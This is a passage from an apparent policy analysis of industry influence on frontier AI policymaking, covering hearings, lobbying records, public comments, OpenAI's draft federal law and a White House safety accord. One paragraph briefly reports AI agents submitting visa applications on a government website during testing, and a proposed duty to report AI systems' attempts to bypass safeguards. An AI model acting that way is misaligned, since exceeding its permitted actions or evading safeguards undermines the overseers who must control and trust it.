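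The Herfindahl score varies even more. It is 476 if each witness counts as a separate participant, and 3,152 if the witnesses are sorted into five groups (eight executives, eight researchers, three media representatives, one state official and Saunders on his own). Moving Saunders, Toner and the three researchers with industry ties into the executives' group raises it to 4,422. Merging groups always raises the score, so a researcher who expects to find concentration can get a higher score by using broader categories.

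"Technology industry" is also a much wider category than frontier developers. Of the witnesses, only Altman and Amodei ran companies devoted to training frontier models, although Smith's company was OpenAI's main backer. Three of the other executives ran small firms that make or detect synthetic media, and they testified at a hearing on election deepfakes. The media representatives all appeared at the hearing on journalism. The hearings' subjects therefore explain much of the witness list, but they explain less well why it includes no trade union, consumer group or civil rights organisation.

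People from different organisations may share the same assumptions, so a witness list can't show insularity. Leach therefore grouped passages of testimony by theme. She found three ideas that executives often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests. Some academics agreed with part of this. Russell, for example, put the cash value of artificial general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more.

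The clearest sign of insularity is the response to a proposed pause in development. Bengio and Russell had both signed a 2023 open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. When they testified, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen". The subcommittee heard from two supporters of a pause, but the proposal had little effect, though Blumenthal may have been accurately predicting what Congress would do.

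Leach is less convincing on where the senators got their ideas. She pairs a remark by Nvidia's William Dally, that the AI genie was already out of its bottle, with a very similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken the phrase from Dally's testimony. Leach gives representative passages but doesn't count how often each idea appeared or was disputed, and she doesn't compare these hearings with ones where industry was absent.

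Hearings are also the most public part of a legislator's contact with the industry. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes lobbyists in 2024 bringing slides and briefing papers to members and their staff to explain how the technology works. Neither those conversations nor the closed forums that Senate leaders held in the same Congress left a transcript. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), a lobbyist for the Center for Humane Technology, which criticises the industry, said he had shared the room with Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates at one of the forums. So the private meetings included at least one critic as well as companies, but outsiders have no simple way to find out who spoke or what effect it had.

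### Evidence in public comments

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must normally invite written comments and consider them before finalizing the rule. Anyone can comment, which makes this the most open formal route into federal policymaking. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, each a proposed rule or a request for information that later led to some government response. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand.

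The researchers began with 13,698 comments and analysed 2,664. They excluded 10,452 for being shorter than two pages, and individuals had written 8,327 of those. Individuals therefore wrote at least 61 per cent of the comments the agencies received, but the length filter removed most of their comments. The researchers also dropped near-identical letters from organised campaigns. In one such pair, an artist and the owner of a small animation business both protested that AI companies had trained on their work without consent or payment.

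The filter is reasonable for a study of evidence, since a short letter rarely cites any. Tran and colleagues also point to earlier research in which mass comments had little measurable effect on final rules. But that finding matters for insularity, because if thousands of people write to an agency and the agency changes nothing, they have taken part without influencing the outcome.

Businesses submitted 709 of the longer comments, more than any other group. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities, government bodies, civil society organisations and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

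That conclusion is limited because the study counted citations. A developer that describes how its unreleased model behaved in a test may cite nothing, yet give the agency information that nobody else could. A company may also put little effort into written comments because it can call the responsible official. The researchers note that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media.

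Commenters' citations to their own organisation's work were heavily concentrated, with 38 of the 779 commenters making 54.8 per cent of them. The 38 came from both inside and outside industry: 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The Herfindahl index would still be low. If the 38 had equal shares, and the others who cited their own work split the rest equally, it would be only about 84, because even a prominent organisation has a small percentage when hundreds take part.

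The same data can be used to calculate a rough external-internal index, counting a citation to one's own organisation as an inside contact. For research articles, the raw counts give +0.97 for trade associations, +0.73 for civil society organisations, +0.69 for businesses and +0.19 for universities. Universities score as the most inward-looking, but mainly because they publish so much research. A professor's citation of a stranger in another department of the same university also counts as an inside contact. An organisation can therefore score as insular because it is large, even when the underlying data are good.

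Tran and colleagues did not measure influence because many of the dockets have not produced a rule. The broader research they review is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on federal rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often acknowledge a comment so that they can defend the rule in court.

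How a government asks for comments also affects who replies. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries and found that the mix of respondents differed greatly, partly because governments publicised the consultations differently. In Australia, individuals sent 161 responses, firms 106 and non-profit organisations 65. Like the American count, these figures show only who wrote in, although they suggest a fairly open process.

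### Lobbyists and their clients

Federal law requires lobbyists to report their clients, their income and the subjects they lobby on. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules, uses the House of Representatives' records. It found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. The number of clients grew from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

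OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted fewer organisations for 2025 (774) in *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*, which Truthout republished. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since Tanglis and O'Grady also searched for data centres and autonomous vehicles. Both counts rose sharply starting in 2023.

Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025, of which 5,016 (82 per cent) involved corporations or their trade groups. The other 1,094 involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), Intuit (51) and Amazon (48).

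By those figures, the field looks crowded or lopsided depending on what counts as a participant. If each client counts as one, the Chamber's share is only 1.5 per cent. Tanglis and O'Grady list the 31 clients with the most lobbyists, and the lowest-ranked had 28. Even if every client outside the list had also hired 28, the Herfindahl score would be only about 51. If all corporate clients count as one participant and all other clients as another, the score is 82² + 18² = 7,048. The second calculation makes sense only if corporations mostly want the same thing.

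OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear among the 31, so neither had more than 28 AI lobbyists that year. Larger technology companies still spend more on lobbying. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying and Alphabet $5.3 million, compared with $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.2 million for OpenAI, according to Issue One (2026), which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Both AI companies spent more in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

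Companies also share lobbyists. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Issue One found that 30 lobbyists from outside firms worked for two or more of the six in the following quarter. Shared lobbyists are one of the few published signs of contact within the industry, though sharing a lobbyist does not mean that two companies share a position.

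Lobbying records have large gaps. Lobbyists report the subject and the institutions they contacted, but they do not have to report which official they met or what the client asked for. Filings also combine AI with other subjects, as when Lockheed Martin listed it on the same line as hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35 fighter. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million in the first three quarters of 2025 from work reported in filings that mentioned AI or related terms, but the firms do not have to divide that income by issue, and the total excludes lobbying by companies' own staff. Searches for "AI" also miss related lobbying, such as when a data centre company reports that it discussed "energy infrastructure".

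### Bletchley Park and the EU code

The British government chose whom to invite to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its published list included governments, international bodies, about 40 companies and industry bodies, and slightly more universities and civil society organisations. This mix was more even by category than the Senate's, but the non-corporate side leaned towards institutions that already worked on AI. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit marginalised the workers and communities most affected. On the second day, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts to discuss testing new models. Counting everyone invited to the summit gives no extra weight to this smaller meeting.

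The European Union allowed much broader participation. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts chaired the working groups and published successive drafts between late 2024 and July 2025. If all participants had equal weight, the Herfindahl score would be about 10.

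Participants did not have equal access. The Commission invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, reasoning that the code was mainly for them to follow, while most other participants relied on written feedback and large online meetings. This is some evidence that a small group had closer access within an open process, but the companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the finished code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

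Some people took part in all three places. Bengio testified in the Senate, attended the Bletchley summit and chaired one of the EU working groups. He does not work for a frontier developer, so a count by employer would classify him as an outsider each time. A study of insularity would do better to treat him as a regular member of the subsystem.

### Do a few companies dominate?

A list of 1,000 lobbying clients is consistent with the view that a few companies dominate. Most of those clients want one provision in one bill, while a handful of developers take part in almost every important decision about frontier models. These developers know the most about their own systems, and governments need their cooperation to test those systems. Six companies signed the White House accord and agreed to supervise themselves with outside auditors: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

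The counts support part of this claim. Corporate clients accounted for 82 per cent of the lobbying pairings, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared at both the Senate hearings and the Bletchley summit. But the parties most affected by a proposed rule nearly always attend discussions about it, so repeated attendance is weak evidence of control.

The companies have lost some important disputes too. Large AI companies favoured a federal standard over separate state laws. Bloomberg Government reports that in 2025 Republican senators objected to a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and their party removed it from a tax and spending bill at the last minute. Trump then tried to restrict state laws through an executive order. The companies' preferred policy made more progress with the president than in Congress, which suggests that their influence depends heavily on who is deciding.

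### Is the field already crowded and divided?

The opposite view is that frontier AI policy already has many powerful participants who want incompatible things. News publishers and broadcasters can afford lobbyists and want AI companies to pay for the material they train on. Electricity companies, hospitals, banks and film studios have their own demands. Fewer than a third of the corporate lobbying pairings in 2025 came from the software and services industry. The chip-maker Nvidia and the developer Anthropic, which both signed the White House accord, have publicly disagreed about restricting chip exports to China. The developers and their investors also finance opposing sides in elections.

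This describes AI policy as a whole well, but it is less certain for frontier AI, because none of the lobbying counts isolates the companies and groups that work on it. A hospital association that wants Medicare to cover an AI scanner and a bank that wants clearer rules on credit scoring both add to the total, though they may not care how the government tests a new frontier model. A researcher could narrow the count to filings about model testing, dangerous capabilities and developers' security, but nobody has published such a count.

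Companies that disagree in public can still share a monopoly, and some proposals would bring rivals closer together. Infobae reported that OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. That protection might make everyone safer, but it would also give rivals a common interest.

Both views are compatible with long lists of participants, so counting attendance won't decide between them. They differ on who wins when participants disagree. A researcher could test this by selecting several dozen decisions on frontier AI and recording what each organisation wanted before the decision. The most useful cases would be those in which frontier developers opposed large companies from other industries. If a few companies dominate, the developers should usually win these cases in both Congress and the agencies, whereas if the field is open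 and divided, the winners should vary by subject and venue.

Even a company that wins repeatedly may simply want what the president already planned to do. To check, a researcher would have to find decisions in which officials changed their position, and then establish whom they had met in between. That requires dated drafts, officials' calendars, visitor records and a list of who saw each draft before publication. With contact records, researchers could also calculate a proper external-internal score, which no published study has yet done for frontier AI. Such records are hard to get. Tran and colleagues had to file freedom-of-information requests even for 146 public comments that agencies had not posted.

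### Should there be only a few participants?

Some people agree that only a few participants have much influence and think this is appropriate. Only a few companies have trained a frontier model, and much of what they know comes from doing it. Perhaps a few hundred people could give a useful answer to an official asking whether a safety test works, and most of them work for those companies. Inviting another hundred organisations would take up officials' time and might reward groups that are good at publicity over those that understand the problem. On this view, a high Herfindahl score shows only that the government has consulted the people who know the subject.

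The argument from scarce expertise is strongest on questions about unreleased models, where the developers and the government's testers may have the only data. It is weaker elsewhere, since the Senate found expert witnesses outside the companies, and universities cited far more research in public comments than businesses did. Former employees can also explain how a company works without having to defend it. Scarce expertise also cannot justify the pattern of lobbying, in which the Chamber of Commerce has more AI lobbyists than any company that builds the models.

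Many of the decisions also involve value judgments. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a power grid, but training a model gives nobody special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should accept in return for cheaper software or faster medical research.

Scarce expertise may justify concentrating policymaking in a small group of specialists, but it doesn't justify insularity. The group could still publish its evidence, invite criticism from people who would bear the risks, and explain why it accepted or rejected their criticism. Outside criticism is more important when few people inside the group can check its work, because the group has fewer other ways to discover its mistakes.

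## How developers and advisers gain and keep influence

Even without sending the most people to a hearing, a company can influence policy by holding test results that officials need, giving a legislator a finished proposal, hiring someone who used to work in the relevant government office, or negotiating directly with the president. Any of these can improve policy, so researchers need a way to tell useful participation from harmful participation.

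### What counts as regulatory capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, use the term regulatory capture only when industry has influenced policymakers through a particular mechanism and the resulting policy goes against the public interest. Their definition excludes cases where a developer persuades an agency to replace a poor safety test with a better one, or where an agency writes a useless rule that no company lobbied for.

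This definition is broader than the one most people in AI policy have in mind. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms seek strict rules to keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues also include rules that are too weak, enforcement that spares particular companies, and agencies that lack the money to do their job.

The second condition is hard to apply because people disagree about the public interest. When Wei and colleagues asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, they got 14 different goals. Someone who prioritizes innovation and someone who prioritizes preventing harm could agree on every fact about a company's lobbying and still disagree about whether it was capture.

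Their evidence comes from 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and foundations, and four with people at European ones. The interviewers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Partway through each interview, they showed the interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The final list has 15 mechanisms.

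| Category | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, procedural obstruction | A lobbyist meets a legislator |
| Incentives | Donations and gifts, private threats, revolving door | A company hires a legislator's chief of staff |
| Information | Agenda-setting, information management, information overload | A company describes a product's benefits and leaves out its risks |
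| Culture | Group identity, relationship networks, status | A legislator adopts the views of a celebrated executive |
| Indirect influence | Academic capture, private regulator capture, public relations, media capture | A company funds a researcher who later advises the government |

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. Only four experts called donations and gifts important, though the interviews predate the AI super PACs of the 2026 elections. Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them saw little sense in discussing barriers to entry when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

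These counts measure what informed people thought was important, not how much any mechanism changed policy, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. The paper lists 15 ways capture could happen, but most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

### Information that developers control

A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do needs access to the model, a good way to test it, and people who understand the results. Developers have most of the access, testing methods and expertise, so they can choose what officials learn. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies were already doing this. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, though developers commonly released such details at the time. Companies also gave officials favourable examples of responsible AI use, which made regulation seem less necessary.

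Technical discussion can also put critics at a disadvantage, even if every statement in it is true. One interviewee compared it to using the military's own statistics to argue with the military about strategy. The military has more of the numbers and can always produce others, so a critic who argues on those terms will probably lose. Groups that object to a use of AI on political grounds and have no engineers may find they have nothing to contribute to the discussion.

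Influence over measurement could last longer than influence over any particular decision. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for models that score above 70 on a hacking test. A model might score 60 if it gets one attempt at each task and 80 if it gets ten. By choosing the number of attempts, the test's designer would decide whether the law covered the model, without any change to the law's wording. Khan (2026) raises this problem in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal of the same name. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, she accepts that developers must help design such tests, but she wants the methods published, outsiders to validate them, and a public body to have the final say.

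Developers also depend on governments, which have classified intelligence and expertise on biological and nuclear weapons that companies lack, although Khan writes that American agencies do not yet have workable arrangements for using these in model tests. Developers also cannot keep a problem entirely private once their systems affect other people. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as a reason to consider making companies report incidents. The force's charter proposes studying a legal duty to report security breaches and AI systems' attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a duty would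 give developers less choice about what to disclose, but officials would still need their help to understand what had happened.

### OpenAI's draft of a federal law

Legislators and their staff have little time, and a finished proposal saves them a lot of work. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) was one of the first complete federal frameworks from a frontier developer. The company published it on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

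The proposal starts from state laws in California and New York and a measure from Illinois, which OpenAI says share core requirements. Congress would copy those requirements into federal law and override state laws on the same risks. Developers would publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, and the large ones would hire an outside auditor every year. Once it had enough staff and expertise, CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

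CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the deadline is 45 days, CAISI has two teams, and each evaluation takes a team 30 days. If five companies submit models on the same day, CAISI would finish two evaluations by day 30, two more by day 60 and the last by day 90. Three companies could therefore release their models before CAISI had finished testing them. With five teams, CAISI would finish all five evaluations by day 30. Whether the requirement worked would therefore depend on CAISI's budget, and it is easier to cut a budget without attracting attention than to repeal a law.

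There is a reasonable case for a deadline, since an agency without one could block a product by doing nothing. Khan also recognises the value of keeping a single government censor from controlling releases. But she objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. Her objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, because suing a developer afterwards does not undo the harm.

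Her other main concern is timing. Congress can cancel state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but the evaluation methods and qualified auditors may take years to develop. In the meantime, companies could face neither state rules nor a working federal system. OpenAI writes that preemption should come with the full framework in place, but Congress could pass preemption first because it is easier, and the proposal has no mechanism to prevent that.

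The proposal might also produce the kind of regulatory capture that Stigler described. OpenAI says that safety rules should not lock in the industry's current structure, but it doesn't say how capable a model must be before the rules apply, or who pays for compliance. A low capability threshold could impose large costs on a start-up just as it began to compete with OpenAI, while a high one would largely avoid the problem.

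Congress had not passed OpenAI's plan when the company signed a much weaker voluntary agreement at the White House in September. Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests. The two companies disagreed on this power, perhaps the most important point in either plan. Still, a legislator who wanted a detailed framework that month could find two from frontier developers, and Khan warns that urgency makes a ready-made plan tempting.

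### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* lets researchers compare what companies requested with what they got. Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, and the White House science office then asked the public for suggestions. It received more than 10,000 responses, according to The Conference Board, a business research organisation. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, compares the plan with responses from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir.

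He found many similarities between the companies' requests and the plan. OpenAI wanted some projects excluded from environmental review, and the plan proposed new exclusions for data centres. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan said the government would explore one. Amazon and Anthropic wanted the government to get better at evaluating models, and the plan gave NIST and other agencies that task.

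Dinesh argues that these similarities can't be a coincidence because agencies have a legal duty to consider public comments. But that duty applies when agencies make binding rules, and the plan was not a rule. It mostly set goals and tasks for the government itself.

A policy may match a request for several reasons. Officials and companies may have wanted the same thing from the start, and Trump's January order had already called for American dominance in AI. Companies may also base their requests on what they expect the government to do. With more than 10,000 responses, almost any sensible provision would match at least one of them.

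How much a match proves depends on how likely it was to happen anyway. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a company influenced some provision. If the provision is a general aim such as cutting red tape, a match might have a probability of 90 per cent with influence and 80 per cent without it. The reader's estimate should then rise only to 33 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

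A specific request is different. If the probability of a match is 60 per cent with influence and 5 per cent without it, the estimate rises to 84 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 0.84

The probabilities are invented, but they show why Meta's permit is better evidence than a shared dislike of regulation. It still isn't proof, because Meta and the officials might both have got the idea from a trade association or an earlier bill.

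Dinesh credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt, because no other big company asked for it. That conclusion looks weaker given the Conference Board's report that other respondents did ask for it, including some who wanted the government to adopt an "open by default" software policy.

Dinesh also treats export controls as a defeat for industry, because Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted looser controls and the plan promised stricter enforcement. But some technology companies wanted tighter limits on chip exports. Before publishing the plan, the administration had also announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export control that Google had criticised as too restrictive. A researcher who judged influence from the plan alone would see that Google lost on this part of it, but would miss that the company had already got much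 of what it wanted elsewhere.

### Moves between companies, think tanks and government

Dean Ball's career suggests that the plan also matched companies' requests because the administration appointed people who already held similar views. Policies can resemble a company's requests in this way even if nobody consults the company. Ball worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and criticised SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's response had named the same bill as an example of the state regulation that federal law should override. Ball joined the White House science office in April 2025, helped to draft the Action Plan, and left in August for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

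The term "revolving door" usually refers to people who move between government and the industry it regulates, taking their contacts and knowledge of how decisions get made. Ball, by contrast, did not come from a developer. Interviewees gave Wei and colleagues two examples of the revolving door. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, the former official Cédric O co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped Mistral. The French case is better evidence because it connects a person to a specific request, whereas Microsoft might have got its second seat without the aide.

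Some people on the Super Intelligence Force also have industry backgrounds. According to Hindustan Times, its three vice chairs include Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Kupor was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Michael was an executive at Uber. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, is an external participant, so he can still contribute after leaving that post.

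Having worked for a developer can also end a government career, as it did for Collin Burns at CAISI. The effect of an industry connection therefore depends on the company and on who is in power.

Khan recognises that a rule against hiring from industry would leave CAISI with few qualified candidates. OpenAI's proposal would let CAISI hire quickly and bring in specialists for temporary periods of public service. Khan points out that the proposal includes no specific safeguards, such as keeping officials out of decisions about a former employer or requiring a wait before they return to industry. Quick hiring wouldn't close the pay gap with industry, which would probably still give many recruits a financial reason to go back.

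Companies can also influence experts who never work for them. Academics often need a company's computers to study large models, which steers research towards questions the company finds useful. One interviewee described asking a small group at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

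A company can gain influence without changing anyone's mind by funding researchers who already agree with it and inviting them onto advisory boards. Each researcher may be sincere, but policymakers will hear the company's side more often.

### Philanthropic funding

Philanthropies that worry about AI risk use some of the same methods. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid for fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said this steered Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms such as discrimination. They also said that strict licensing would protect the leading developers, and that Open Philanthropy had ties to two of them. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested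 in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it has no policy agenda and that fellows take direction from their host offices. If so, that answers the charge that funders tell fellows what to do, but a programme could still select applicants who already take catastrophic risk seriously without ever instructing them, much as a company can fund academics who already agree with it.

Coefficient Giving supports some groups that want rules developers oppose, which a funder mainly interested in protecting an investment would have little reason to do. This makes it harder to argue that philanthropic money serves the developers. The charge of insularity is more plausible, at least where congressional fellows, the think tanks they consult and the academics they invite all depend on one funder.

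Wei and colleagues would not call this regulatory capture, because their definition applies only to industry. A philanthropy could have more influence than any company, and use it badly, without meeting that definition. They also recommend more funding independent of industry, and safety-minded philanthropies are among the few large sources of it. RAND, whose ethics committee approved their study, has received Open Philanthropy grants. The grants suggest how hard it is to find expertise that neither the industry nor its best-funded critics have paid for, but they don't show that the study is biased.

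### The White House Accord

Some frontier policy comes directly from meetings between the government and a few companies. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Their complaint was reasonable, because companies can't prepare for rules they haven't seen.

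The next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public. Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had sent in proposals for the AI Action Plan and Microsoft had agreed to let CAISI test its models. No small developer signed either.

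The accord's four layers of control cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. SpaceX attended in place of xAI.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
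| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the process and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices themselves. Two of them could therefore pass audits after testing for different things.

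These meetings also bring competitors together. Khan had warned in June that legal protection for sharing safety information could let developers coordinate on when to release models and how capable a model must be before restrictions apply. The accord gives no such protection, but its meetings could still allow that coordination. The risk would be lower if the companies published the standards and let outsiders comment before adopting them.

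The accord's wording allows for later laws based on its measures. That may be its most important effect, because voluntary commitments can become the starting point for regulation. The companies' minimum standards are due on 31 January 2027, about a day before the Super Intelligence Force must report to Trump, so the force will have the companies' version available if it wants something ready to recommend.

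The government has not left everything to the companies, however. At its first meeting, the force adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, quotes Clayton as saying the force had also set out a way to make sure companies implement the accord. Clayton expects the rules to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, both of which can enforce their rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative who helped draft a federal AI bill, criticised the force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

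It is too early to call the accord regulatory capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. The companies clearly took part, but they may not have needed to persuade Trump, who already opposed new AI rules and said that the firms should police themselves. It is also unclear how good the outcome will be. Strict audits with published results could make models safer than they were without federal rules, while weak audits might only give Congress an excuse to wait.

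### When developers disagree or lose

Developers do not always get what they want from the government, even when it needs their products. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon put its models to "any lawful use", because it wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". An analysis from Fudan University treats the dispute as evidence that the government would not accept a supplier's own limits in national security contracts. A federal court later issued an injunction against the designation.

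The government had other suppliers, and the rivalry that makes it hard for developers to act together also made it easier to punish Anthropic. If a few developers controlled the subsystem together, we might have expected the Pentagon to avoid the fight or the other companies to make it harder. Anthropic got relief from a court, where its relationships with officials mattered much less. But the dispute was still between a frontier developer and a government department, and the people whom the restrictions would have protected from surveillance had no direct part in negotiating the contract.

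OpenAI's change of position on state laws is also hard to explain if developers simply dictate policy. In its 2025 response on the Action Plan, the company asked for a "voluntary partnership" with the federal government and protection from state rules on frontier models. By June 2026 it was describing state laws as the foundation for federal legislation and accepting a compulsory evaluation by CAISI. It may have changed its mind about the risks, or decided that a single federal law with mild requirements was better than a growing number of state ones. If it was the latter, OpenAI still hoped to limit the states' power, but their laws had already changed what it could realistically ask for.

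## How the public image of AI is set

A developer can argue for light regulation more easily if legislators see AI mainly as a source of growth than if they see it as a danger. Companies, officials and campaigners therefore compete to establish their own policy image of AI. The image also affects who seems qualified to decide. An intelligence official seems a sensible choice to oversee AI if people see it mainly as a military asset, while a labour committee seems more suitable if they see it mainly as a threat to wages.

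### Five competing images

Five images account for much of the argument about frontier AI.

| Image | Main promoters | Problem it names | Natural decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine of growth | Investors, most developers, economic departments | Regulation and slow adoption delay the benefits | Companies and markets, with government support |
| Race with China | The Trump administration, national security officials, some developers | A rival power could take the lead | The president, and defence and intelligence agencies |
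| Source of present harms | Civil rights groups, critical academics | Discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour | Courts, consumer and civil rights agencies, affected communities |
| Catastrophic danger | Safety researchers, some developers and their employees | People could lose control of AI or use it for mass attacks | Testing institutes, security agencies, international bodies |
| Threat to jobs and household bills | Trade unions, writers and actors, opponents of data centres | Lost work and dearer electricity | Legislatures, state utility regulators, local councils |

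The same event can support several of these images, even among people who agree on the facts. Suppose a new model finds a thousand security flaws in hospital software over a weekend. An investor may see a valuable product, while a defence official may worry that China will soon have the same tool. A safety researcher may ask what would happen if the model attacked hospitals on its own. A patients' group may want to know why hospitals trusted such poor software with medical records, and the staff who used to look for flaws may fear for their jobs.

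The image of AI as a threat to jobs and a cause of higher bills takes the least technical knowledge to understand. Hollywood writers went on strike over the use of AI in scripts, and the actors' union wanted safeguards on the use of its members' likenesses (Cheung, 2024, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*). Both groups could bargain with the studios over these issues without involving a frontier developer. People who fear that a data centre will raise their electricity bills can complain to a local council or a state utility regulator.

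### Early US policy documents

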